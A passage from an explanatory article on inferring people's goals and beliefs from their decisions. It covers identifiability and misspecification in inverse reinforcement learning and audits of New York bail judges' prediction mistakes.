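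That last result doesn't hold when payoffs also depend on something the researcher can't see, as they usually do in practice. The uncertain part of the payoff is still identifiable. But when beliefs are unknown, Kristensen and Zhu could show that the known part is identifiable only if those beliefs are fairly close to the truth. An auditor who suspects a serious false belief can't comfortably assume that they are.

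### Facts that change only beliefs

Kristensen and Zhu also assume that the researcher knows which facts affect which part of the problem. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that a fact affects one part but not another. Auditors most often need to assume that a fact affects what the decision-maker believes but not how much it values the outcomes.

For example, two men of the same age and health might each have a true 20% risk of prostate cancer. The first has a family history and a slightly raised blood test result. The second has no family history but a higher test result. The doctor orders a biopsy only for the second. If neither family history nor the test result changes B or C, the doctor must have thought the second man was more likely to have cancer. Since their risks were equal, the doctor was wrong about at least one of them.

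One pair of patients proves little, since the doctor may have made a mistake or noticed something else. With many patients, the auditor can compare thresholds. Suppose the doctor starts ordering biopsies at a true risk of 25% (odds of one to three) for men with a family history and 14.3% (one to six) for other men. Because the utilities are the same for both groups, the doctor must believe the odds are the same at both thresholds. The doctor therefore underestimates the odds for men with a family history by half, relative to the other men.

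This identifies the relative error but not its source. The doctor may judge the odds correctly for men without a family history and halve them for men with one, in which case B is 6C. Or the doctor may judge the odds correctly for men with a family history and double them for men without one, in which case B is 3C. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to know what the doctor believes about one of the groups, for instance because a risk calculator supplied the estimate.

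The auditor can't confirm the exclusion restriction from the records alone and has to defend it with outside knowledge, such as what patients say they want. Family history might violate it, because a man whose father died of prostate cancer may dread a missed cancer more than other men do, and a doctor who takes this into account has a higher B for him. Age would be a worse choice, since it changes both the risk of cancer and the years of life that treatment might save. When the restriction holds, it can reveal a lot. Kristensen and Zhu describe 2021 work by An and colleagues that used exclusion restrictions to recover both preferences and false beliefs about the effects of actions from sequences of decisions.

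### The same goals under different conditions

The two benefits officers each checked 73% of claims, but they would have behaved differently if a supervisor had taken over the checked claims. Suppose an auditor finds a second office where a supervisor does take them over, and where officers with the same goals as those in the first office check 2% of claims. With β = 1, the 2% rate implies that checking a claim is worth about 4 less to them than deciding it unchecked. In the first office, checking a claim and then deciding it was worth 1 more than deciding it unchecked. Making the decision on a checked claim must therefore be worth about 5, so the officers in both offices are like Officer 1, who dislikes checking but enjoys making a well-founded decision.

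Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much an experimenter could learn by changing conditions at will. They distinguish two reasons why a reward may be unidentifiable. The choice of scale never affects behaviour, and the experiment may have been uninformative. If someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to square X, the auditor can't tell whether square Y, which is on that path, is also rewarded. A maze with X eleven steps away and Y only four may settle the question.

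An experimenter who could send the decision-maker from any state to any other could remove all the ambiguities of this second kind. Amin and Singh first find the most and least valuable states by offering choices between pairs. Each experiment offers many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. They then measure a given state's value by offering a choice between staying in it and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the decision-maker is indifferent. Ramsey measured utilities with similar gambles. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so about 27 would measure 1,000 states to within 1% of the gap between best and worst.

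No auditor has that much power over a hospital. Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. Their algorithm uses a series of mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They proved that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

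Auditors more often have to make do with differences that already exist, such as two hospitals with different equipment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when two experts with the same reward are enough. Each expert's choices leave one unknown value V(s) per state, which is the freedom behind potential shaping. But the two experts share a reward r(s, a), so for every state and action

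(1/β) × log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ × Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) × V₁(s′) = (1/β) × log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ × Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) × V₂(s′)

Both sides equal r(s, a), and π₁ and π₂ are the experts' policies. With n states there are 2n unknown values. The equations determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when their coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1. An auditor can check this before collecting any decisions, because the matrix contains only the discount factors and the transition probabilities. In 100 simulated problems with 18 states and randomly generated dynamics, the rank was always the required 35. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other.

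Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the situation, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what the experts do. A reward that fits the data may still predict the right behavior in new conditions. In a simulated grid with changing winds, data from four experts facing different winds did not identify the reward, but any reward that fitted all four gave the right policy under a new pattern of wind. In a model of a company's investments, the researchers could identify the reward after assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, capital and investment.

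The main weakness for an auditor is that both papers assume decision-makers understand their environments. Varying the environment removes the ambiguity between rewards, but it does not separate a false belief from an unusual goal. If the officers in the second office hadn't heard about the supervisor, they would have kept checking 73% of claims, and an auditor who assumed they knew would have greatly overestimated how much they liked checking. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as conditions change over time, which avoids assuming that two people share a goal. But the auditor would still need to know when the expert noticed the change. Reddy, Dragan and Levine instead varied the tasks, whose goals they knew, to find false beliefs.

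### Asking for the belief

It may be simpler to ask decision-makers what they believe. If the two doctors with the 25% threshold wrote down a probability of cancer before each decision, Doctor 1 would start ordering biopsies at a stated risk of 25% and Doctor 2 at 14.3%. The auditor could then infer that B is 3C for the first and 6C for the second. This assumes that the doctors state their probabilities honestly and act on them.

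The doctors' honesty is doubtful when they know that an auditor will read their numbers, since either could write down whatever figure justifies the decision. Paying them for accuracy does not solve this if they care about the outcome. Tsakas showed this with the paralysed man's wife, who would report a 90% chance of recovery while believing it was 10%. Such reports can also mislead researchers who study wishful thinking. If an expert with the same information put the man's chance at 10%, the researchers might conclude that his wife was deceiving herself, when she was only responding sensibly to the payments.

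Tsakas proposes asking about a proxy from which the auditor can work out the belief. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has a 50% chance of having received the drug instead of a placebo. The wife doesn't know which he got. The researcher asks her how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he does not. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so the usual payments for accuracy give her an incentive to be honest.

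Say she answers 12.5% and 75%. Let x be her overall probability that he recovers, allowing for the chance that he got the drug. Her answers have to average out to the known 50%:

0.125x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.4, so the probability that he both had the placebo and recovers is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives 10%, so she believes he has a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. Once we know her belief, we can also infer her utilities from her insurance choices.

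Few audits can arrange a drug trial, but Tsakas shows that unreliable evidence also works. The researcher might tell the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that this doctor is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan who guesses. The researcher has to say that half of the doctors *who predicted recovery* are experts. If she hears instead that half of all the doctors are experts, the prediction is evidence about whether this doctor is one, and the strength of that evidence depends on the belief the researcher is trying to measure.

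The method also assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but many people respond too weakly to evidence. Suppose the wife does, so that her odds for the placebo are the correct odds raised to the power of 0.7. She would answer 20.4% and 68.3%, and the same calculation would put her belief at about 16%. Tsakas suggests measuring this tendency in a separate task where the right answer is known, such as guessing which urn a ball came from, and correcting for it. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how well people cope with such questions.

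A sincere answer may also fail to describe the belief behind an action. The language model that walked into walls answered correctly, when asked, that the way was blocked. People asked about a decision they made last year may have since learned how it turned out. An auditor would do better to collect probabilities at the time of each decision, although writing one down may make a doctor think harder and so change the behaviour under audit.

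### How much of the answer is the prior?

When none of this evidence is available, the auditor can still use a prior to say which explanations are more plausible. Jarrett and colleagues fix the utilities in advance, which amounts to using a prior that puts all its weight on one set of goals. A prior always produces an answer but adds no evidence about the particular decision-maker, so the auditor needs to check how much of the answer came from the data.

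By Bayes' rule, data that two explanations predict equally well do not change the odds between them. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is an 80% chance that a doctor is like Doctor 1 and a 20% chance that the doctor is like Doctor 2. Seeing ten thousand biopsy decisions that both would make equally often would leave those probabilities unchanged. Now suppose the hospital introduces an accurate risk calculator, and the doctor orders a biopsy for a patient at 20% risk. If Doctor 2 would do this 90% of the time and Doctor 1 only 10%, this one decision raises the probability that the doctor is like Doctor 2 from 20% to 69%.

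An auditor can make the same comparison in a complicated model by setting the posterior beside the prior, then repeating the analysis with a different prior. The auditor can also simulate ten times as many records. If the range of plausible answers hardly narrows, more data of that kind won't help.

A prior that gives every value equal weight is not neutral either. The follow-up data at the start of this section limited B/C to between 1 and 13. An auditor who treats every ratio in that range as equally likely will report an average of 7, which corresponds to treating patients from a risk of 12.5%. Another who treats every threshold from 7.1% to 50% as equally likely will report an average of about 29%, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.5. Both auditors used the same table and assumed the doctor's beliefs were accurate. They would do better to report the whole range first, then explain what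 each prior adds.

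## How wrong is the inference when the model of the decision-maker is wrong?

A hospital's prescribing system offers two equally effective drugs and preselects one. A doctor keeps that default 80% of the time. The log-odds of keeping it are ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so an auditor who assumes softmax choice with β = 1 infers that the doctor values the default drug 1.39 units more than the other. But suppose habit adds 2 to the log-odds, because the doctor often clicks through without reading. The doctor's real preference for the default drug is then 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, which means the doctor prefers the other drug and would choose it about 65% of the time if the system preselected neither.

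A wrong noise level does much less damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that it generally changes only the scale of the inferred reward. If there is no habit and β is really 2, the doctor's true preference for the default is 0.69, not the inferred 1.39. The auditor overestimates the strength of the preference but still correctly identifies which drug the doctor prefers.

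Statisticians call a model misspecified when it does not match the real decision-maker. Even under a correct model, several explanations can fit the observed actions, but a misspecified model can produce a single, precise answer that is wrong.

### Which mismatches are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from the usual models of a decision-maker still allow a correct inference. They assumed unlimited data, so that any error had to come from the model. Because an inferred reward can differ from the real one in ways that don't matter, they used two standards of correctness. The first requires both rewards to have the same best policies. The second requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which an auditor would need in order to compare a doctor's present habits with an imperfect alternative.

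An auditor who assumes softmax choice will identify the best policies correctly as long as, in every situation, the decision-maker takes the best action more often than any other and takes each of the others at least occasionally. The mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The doctor with the clicking habit fails this condition because they usually choose the drug they like less. To rank all the policies correctly, the auditor can be wrong only about the value of β. For example, if a doctor is more careless at night than by day, an auditor who assumes a single β will still identify the best policies but may misjudge how the others compare.

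An auditor who wrongly assumes that the decision-maker never makes mistakes has no guarantee under either standard. In simulations, Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by how much of the real reward an ideal planner would obtain by pursuing it. A method that assumed perfect planning scored 98% of the maximum when the simulated decision-maker did plan perfectly, and 9% when it made softmax errors.

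### Small errors that reverse the answer

The usual models meet neither standard when the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and most unrelated pairs score about 0.5. However small the mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics, these models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but had left the question for later.

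The benefits office shows how this happens. Suppose an officer discounts each later step by 0.9, but the auditor assumes 0.8.

| | Officer's real reward | A reward the auditor might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Check a new claim | −1 | 8.3 |
| Decide a checked claim | 5 | −6 |
| Decide a new claim unchecked | 3 | 3 |
| Check, then decide (discount 0.8) | 3 | 3.5 |
| Check, then decide (discount 0.9) | 3.5 | 2.9 |

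The officer values checking first at 3.5 and deciding at once at 3, and with β = 1 checks 62% of claims. The auditor assumes a discount factor of 0.8 and infers a reward that gives the same two values, so it fits the records perfectly. But with the officer's real discount factor, that reward makes checking worth only 2.9, less than deciding at once. The auditor has moved reward from one step to another, as in potential shaping, but used the wrong discount factor to do it.

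If the auditor had assumed 0.89, the same reversal would have required rewards of 56.9 for checking and −60 for deciding a checked claim. Most auditors would dismiss those numbers as absurd. But the theorem covers the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards breaks the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which rewards are considered might restore it, but the limits must not exclude the real reward.

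A mistake about the dynamics a decision-maker expects can also reverse the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the ground may be slippery, so that an attempt to go right leads straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose someone loses 1 for a straight move and gains 2 for a diagonal one. If they believe the ground is slippery, they expect to gain 1 on average from trying to go right, so they keep trying. An auditor who assumes they expect firm ground would infer that they like moving straight right, the one rightward move they dislike. An auditor makes the same kind of mistake by assuming that a doctor knows a drug's true effects when the doctor believes something else.

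Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the measured choice probabilities can reverse the inferred ranking. This matters because auditors see only a sample of decisions. The simplest case is someone who slightly prefers one option but would behave almost identically if they slightly preferred the other. An auditor can handle that case by reporting that the preference is too weak to determine.

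### Options the decision-maker never had

An auditor compares what someone did with what they could have done, and may be wrong about the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a larger, cheaper packet with dull packaging. An observer who thinks the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

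The researchers tested such mistakes on four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one list, and an observer inferred the person's reward as if the choice came from a different list. The researchers measured regret, meaning the reward lost by acting on that inference instead of one based on the person's actual list. They sorted the mismatches into five classes by how the lists overlapped and whether the person's list included the best route overall.

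The median regret was zero in every class, so at least half of the mismatches did no harm. Average regret was 2.06 in the worst class, slightly more than the 2 units that reaching the goal was worth, and 0.23 or less in the others. In the worst class, the observer's list included a better route that the person did not have and omitted some routes that the person did have, so the person's choice could be the worst route on the observer's list. In one such case, the observer concluded that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, when the opposite was true.

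Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, because that makes the worst class less likely. This is a reasonable default for a robot, but it can also cause errors. The shopper's observer went wrong by including the cheaper packet. In another of their experiments, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and an observer who allowed for one more route, which avoided the lava, had a regret of 0.67. An auditor can often do better by finding out what was available. If a judge sent someone to prison when the treatment programme had no places, the sentence is not evidence that the judge prefers prison to treatment.

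### Does a better model give a better answer?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether reward estimates steadily become more accurate as the model of the decision-maker does.

Their first theorem is discouraging. It applies when actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. For any set of records, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose real reward is very far from the inferred one. To construct this person, the researchers changed the model's behaviour only at the exact actions in the records. Such a driver might strongly like pressing the pedal 31.4% of the way down, but not 31.3% or 31.5%, which is a bias real people are unlikely to have.

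Their second theorem rules out such cases and gives a limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one. The theorem requires choices to respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, so an auditor can't assume it holds.

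In their experiments, the reward error grew gradually with the model error. Some simulated people on a grid underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were short-sighted. The researchers also used *Lunar Lander*, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. They recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They then gave the observer a series of models, from a near-perfect player to this program. The observer's estimates of the landing position became more accurate as the models became more like the real players.

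These results are more reassuring for some audits than for others, because in each experiment the observer had to infer only one number, and the theory assumes that only one reward fits the data. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because two very small rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

The optimistic view holds in the default drug example, where there is only one unknown preference and a habit that adds 0.1 to the log-odds shifts the estimate by only 0.1. The auditor got the sign wrong because the habit added 2, which is a large error in the model. A small error can distort the estimates much more when an auditor infers separate rewards for dozens of steps.

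### Learning the biases, or knowing them already

One way to deal with a wrong model of the decision-maker is to learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tested this on twelve kinds of simulated decision-maker. With a neural network based on perfect planning, the average score was 67% of the maximum reward. With one based on softmax choice, where the decision-maker is more likely to choose better options, it was 80%. When the network instead learned how each decision-maker planned, the average was 90% if the researchers supplied the goals for some tasks, and 86% if they assumed only that the decision-maker was fairly good at the tasks.

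Learning therefore helped, despite the network's imprecise planning, but the 90% depended on a lot of information that auditors seldom have. The researchers gave the network 8,000 examples of behaviour, along with the goal in 7,000 of them. Schwarzer and colleagues, whose method also needs examples with known rewards, report nearly the best possible performance on the same test.

A known bias can also make goals easier to infer, as with the tempted diner. In one simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver had one of four goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic whatever the goal, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so watching this driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about the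 goal.

The observer benefited because its model correctly specified how far ahead the driver planned. When Chan and colleagues instead had the observer assume softmax choice, its conclusions could be worse than its prior. The same can happen in the default-drug example. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the doctor prefers the default by 0.61 or the other drug by 0.61. If eight of ten prescriptions are for the default, an auditor who ignores the habit will be 98% sure that the doctor prefers the default, while one who allows for the habit will put the probability at 28%. If the pattern continues, more records will make the first auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

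An approximate model of the bias is often enough to avoid this. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed softmax choice, and so did an observer who knew that the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. However, the simulated people had only one bias each, and a real doctor may be short-sighted, overconfident and in a hurry all at once.

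### Why good prediction is not enough

An auditor can test a model by fitting it to some of the records and predicting the rest. Bad predictions mean something is wrong with the model, but the inferred goal may still be wrong even when the predictions are good. For example, a model in which the doctor prefers the default and a model in which the doctor keeps it out of habit both predict that the doctor will keep the default in 80% of new cases.

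Shah and colleagues used several methods to infer the goals of a perfect planner. Then they moved the walls of the grid, kept the rewards the same, and tested how well each method predicted the planner's moves.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Reward earned by pursuing the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model of a perfect planner | 26% | 98% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known goals | 62% | 87% |
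| Planner and goals learned together, starting from near-perfect planning | 64% | 89% |
| Planner and goals learned together, with no such starting point | 72% | 3% |

The method that predicted moves best was almost useless for finding the goal. It had learned the planner and the reward together, without constraints on either, so the learned planner could compensate for a meaningless reward. The exact model found the goal but predicted moves poorly, perhaps partly because several moves were often equally good and the model gave no way to tell which one the planner would choose.

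More data would not necessarily correct an inference based on the wrong model. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), simulated learners repeatedly chose among several options. Working backwards from their choices with the wrong choice rule left an error even when the calculation used their exact choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when a decision-maker does not follow the model assumed by maximum-entropy methods, the calculation still gives a well-defined reward, but it need not be the decision-maker's actual reward.

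Prediction is more informative when conditions change so that the rival explanations predict different choices. If the hospital ticks the other drug instead, a doctor who really prefers the original default drug should still choose it 80% of the time, while a doctor with the habit should choose it only 7% of the time. A change of conditions is not enough by itself, since moving the walls of the grid did not expose the meaningless reward. The auditor has to work out beforehand what each explanation predicts.

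### Rival models and simulated doctors

When no such change is available, the auditor can fit several models and see whether they agree. In the default drug example, assuming a habit strength of 0, 1 or 2 gives an inferred preference of 1.39, 0.39 or −0.61. The conclusion reverses once the habit strength exceeds 1.39, so the auditor can report that threshold and look for evidence of how strong such habits usually are, for example from other forms where the doctor has no reason to prefer either answer.

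The rival models should include different kinds of mistake as well as different amounts of noise. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds attention into the planner to estimate people's biases from their behaviour. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the assumed rationality of people's ratings for each AI response they judge. It argues that lowering it for a whole scenario would also discard the judgements of people who had avoided the bias. In the softmax formula, though, a lower β only makes a choice count for less, so the auditor would give less weight to the doctor's clicks but would not infer that the doctor prefers the other drug.

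The auditor can also test the whole method on simulated doctors whose beliefs and goals are known. Chan and colleagues explain that real people cannot replace them because a researcher would need assumptions about a person's biases to find out the real goal against which to check the inferred one. The auditor can generate as many simulated records as the real file contains, run the analysis, and see how often it recovers the doctors' beliefs and goals.

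Some of the simulated doctors should break the method's assumptions. *MAVRL* (2026), which infers rewards from a mixture of comparisons, demonstrations and ratings, includes such tests. In some, the researchers generated very noisy comparisons and demonstrations but had the method treat them as coming from a nearly rational person. A wrong noise level could matter more with mixed sources than with a single source, because it can give one kind of evidence too much weight.

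An auditor shouldn't use the method on real doctors if it can't recover the goals of simulated ones. Passing this test shows only that the method can handle the kinds of mistake the auditor thought to simulate. For example, if every simulated doctor reads the form, the test doesn't show what the method would infer about a doctor who clicks through it without reading.

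## What have such audits found about judges and doctors?

Audits of real judges and doctors have compared their decisions with what happened afterwards, because researchers cannot look up a real person's beliefs and goals as they can a simulated doctor's. The main studies of bail judges, radiologists and emergency doctors all found errors that unusual goals alone do not explain well. But in each study, the researchers had to make assumptions about those goals and consider whether the decision-maker knew something that the records left out.

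### Outcomes that decisions hide

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person will return to court. An auditor can later see whether a released defendant came back, but nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the problem also affects anyone testing an AI system on past cases, because the people the system is meant to help have already determined which outcomes are in the data.

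The judge presumably detained the defendants who seemed more likely to flee, so the auditor can't assume that they resemble the released ones. A better approach is to compare judges. Many courts assign cases in rotation, so each judge hears a similar mix of defendants, and some judges are much stricter than others. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, describe a 1932 study from New Jersey in which the strictest judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. They count at least 136 studies that have used differences of this kind.

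Suppose two judges hear similar defendants, with these invented results:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned to court | 56% | 72% |
| Released and failed to appear | 14% | 18% |
| Detained | 30% | 10% |

If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 18% and 28% would have failed to appear. The same range applies to the strict judge's defendants, because the two groups are alike. Those whom the strict judge released and who then failed to appear make up 14% of that judge's defendants. That leaves between 4 and 14 percentage points for the 30% whom the strict judge detained, so between 13% and 47% of the detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. Without the lenient judge's records, that share could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

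This calculation assumes that the rota gives both judges similar defendants, and that a judge affects whether people return to court only by releasing or detaining them. Chyn and colleagues note that the second assumption would be false if the same judges also decided who gets a court-appointed lawyer, and having one affected whether people return. Many studies of this type also need to assume monotonicity, meaning that a stricter judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge detains, but the limits of 13% and 47% do not depend on it.

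### When can an auditor prove a mistake?

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out what an auditor can infer from such limits. In his model, a judge sees the case's recorded facts and some private information, forms a belief about the risk, and chooses the option with the higher expected utility. As with the biopsies, the judge therefore detains a defendant when the believed risk is above a threshold. The threshold is higher for a judge who cares more about not detaining people who would have returned to court, and lower for one who cares more about missed court dates.

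A judge's beliefs count as accurate if they match the real risk on average among defendants with the same recorded facts. Where outcomes are missing, the beliefs only have to match a risk consistent with the data. A judge makes "systematic prediction mistakes" if no combination of permitted goals, accurate beliefs and private information could have produced the judge's decisions.

Rambachan proved that an auditor cannot find such a mistake without two further assumptions. One is an exclusion restriction, meaning that some recorded facts affect the judge's beliefs but not the judge's goals. Without this restriction, the auditor could explain almost any pattern by giving each group of defendants its own threshold. For example, a judge who released people with many missed court dates and detained people with none might think it worse to detain people who had missed many. This explanation works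 as long as the detained defendants in each group could have been at least as risky as the released ones.

The other assumption has to limit how many detained defendants would have fled if released, which the records don't show. Without a limit, every detained defendant might have been certain to flee, and the judge might have known it. Any detention threshold between the highest risk among released groups and 100% would then fit the records.

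With both assumptions in place, the auditor can look for defendants whom the judge ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the judge's goals may depend on race and age but on nothing else in the file. Among defendants of the same race and age, the judge then has one threshold. Everyone released was at or below it, and everyone detained was at or above it. For any two groups g and h of these defendants, it follows that

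failure rate of those released from g ≤ highest possible failure rate of those detained from h

Suppose the table above describes a low-risk group, and half of the people the strict judge released from a high-risk group failed to appear. The judge then released people with an average risk of 50% while detaining others whose average risk was at most 47%, which no single threshold allows. If 45% of those released from the high-risk group had failed to appear, a threshold between 45% and 47% would fit, and the judge would pass the test, though possibly by luck.

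The test makes a large allowance for information that the judge had but the data lack, such as warning signs noticed in court. Only 20% of the low-risk defendants whom the strict judge released failed to appear, but the test allows for the detained ones being more than twice as likely to do so if released. Rambachan built on Caplin and Martin's test of whether a decision-maker could do better by switching from one action to another, extending it to cases where outcomes are missing and goals are unknown.

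The test makes much less allowance for slips. A judge with accurate beliefs who made softmax errors would sometimes release a risky defendant and detain a safe one, and could fail the test for that reason alone. A failure therefore rules out the combination of error-free choice, accurate beliefs and goals of the assumed kind, but it doesn't by itself show that the beliefs were false.

### Twenty-five judges in New York

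Rambachan applied the test to bail decisions in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports the same analysis in more detail. The main sample had about 569,000 cases and 265 judges. The test covered the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. These judges released 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released failed to appear.

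Even 5,000 cases are too few to compare every type of defendant separately. Recording each fact only as yes or no still gave 134,062 types, with about four cases each in the whole sample. The researchers therefore trained a statistical model on defendants released by other judges, used it to predict each defendant's risk, and sorted defendants into ten groups by that prediction. When comparing a released defendant who failed to appear with one who returned, the model rated the first as riskier about 69% of the time. This is typical of the field, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial risk tools that scored between 64% and 73% on the same measure.

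| Facts that may affect the judge's goals | Judges who failed | After correcting for repeated testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because a test that wrongly fails 5% of judges would fail about one of the 25 by chance. The lowest corrected figure, 20% (five judges), is the basis for the study's main claim that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. Strictly, the claim covers only the 25 busiest judges, who may not be typical of the other 240. The figure in the last row is higher than the others even though it allows the judges more varied goals, probably because the researchers also recalculated the risk groups.

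For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest error involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest groups. When the researchers tested only the middle six groups, every judge passed. They also calculated what share of a judge's cases they would have to set aside for the rest to fit accurate beliefs and consistent goals. When goals could depend on race and age, the median share among the judges who failed was 31%.

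Rambachan then asked what false beliefs would explain the failures. Wherever the data were informative, the judges acted as if they saw too little difference between the safest and the riskiest defendants. For example, suppose the true risk of failing to appear is 20% in one group and 80% in another, so the odds are sixteen times as high in the second group. A judge who believes the risks are 33% and 67% thinks the odds are only four times as high, as does a judge who believes they are 43% and 75%. The method can't tell these two judges apart, just as the comparison of men with and without a family history of prostate cancer could show only the doctor's relative error. A judge who knew the risks but often made mistakes when deciding could also appear to react too little to differences in risk.

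The share of judges who fail depends heavily on how the test defines the outcome. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted re-arrest as well as failure to appear, at least 64% of judges failed. This does not necessarily mean these judges were worse at predicting crime, because New York asked judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. A judge who did so could look mistaken in a test that included re-arrest. When the researchers treated missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes, the figure was 20% again.

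Another weak point is the assignment of cases. Statistical checks supported random assignment overall and in every subgroup except young Black defendants. The imbalances were small, but most of the judges' largest errors involved Black defendants. The researchers also found high failure rates without relying on random assignment, by assuming that detained defendants' risk was at most a fixed multiple of that of similar released defendants. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so none of these figures describes its courts today.

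The main result changed little between the draft and the published article. The abstract of Rambachan's published article (2024), *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, repeats the figure of at least 20% but refers to "misconduct risk" where the draft had failure to appear. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes the outcome in the published article as whether the person comes to court, so the change may be only in wording. The news report also quotes a figure of at least 32% from the article, which appears in the draft both for goals that depend on race and felony charges and for a version of the test that considers whether defendants can pay their bail. The report misinterprets the 20%, which is a share of judges, as meaning that algorithms would predict court appearances 20% more accurately than judges do.

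### Would an algorithm decide better?

An earlier and better-known study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), compared New York's judges with an algorithm trained to predict risk. In simulations where the algorithm decided whom to release, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

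These gains do not prove that any judge held a false belief. An algorithm can beat the judges by a standard that they weren't trying to meet. Kleinberg and colleagues called one version of this problem omitted-payoff bias, where judges base their decisions on an outcome other than the one the algorithm predicts. According to Rambachan, inferring mistakes from a comparison that pools all the judges requires assuming that every judge has the same goals, that those goals are the same for every defendant, and that all judges have equally good private information. His own test examines one judge at a time and drops all three assumptions, but its result is less dramatic. The 2018 study and the technical report do not independently confirm each other, since they used the same city's records and Ludwig worked on both.

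Rambachan also simulated replacing judges with an algorithm and found that the benefit depends on which decisions the algorithm takes over. He scored each arrangement by a weighted total of missed court dates and unnecessary detentions. Because the outcomes of detained defendants are uncertain, he compared the algorithm and the judge by the worst score each could have, given the data.

Replacing the judges who failed the test, but only for the safest and riskiest defendants, never made the worst case worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them for all defendants helped at most of the weights he tried, but brought no gain or did harm when an unnecessary detention counted as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date. At some weights, it made the worst case up to 25% worse. Replacing the judges who had passed the test could also do harm.

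Replacing the judges who failed the audit entirely with the algorithm made outcomes worse at the weights where it released about as many people as they did. That suggests the judges' goals were already close to the ones Rambachan had assumed. If so, replacing them did little to correct their goals and lost whatever they had learned about defendants in court. These results come from simulations in which the algorithm's decision is final, whereas real courts use such tools as advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons of judges with algorithms have had mixed results, and that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them.

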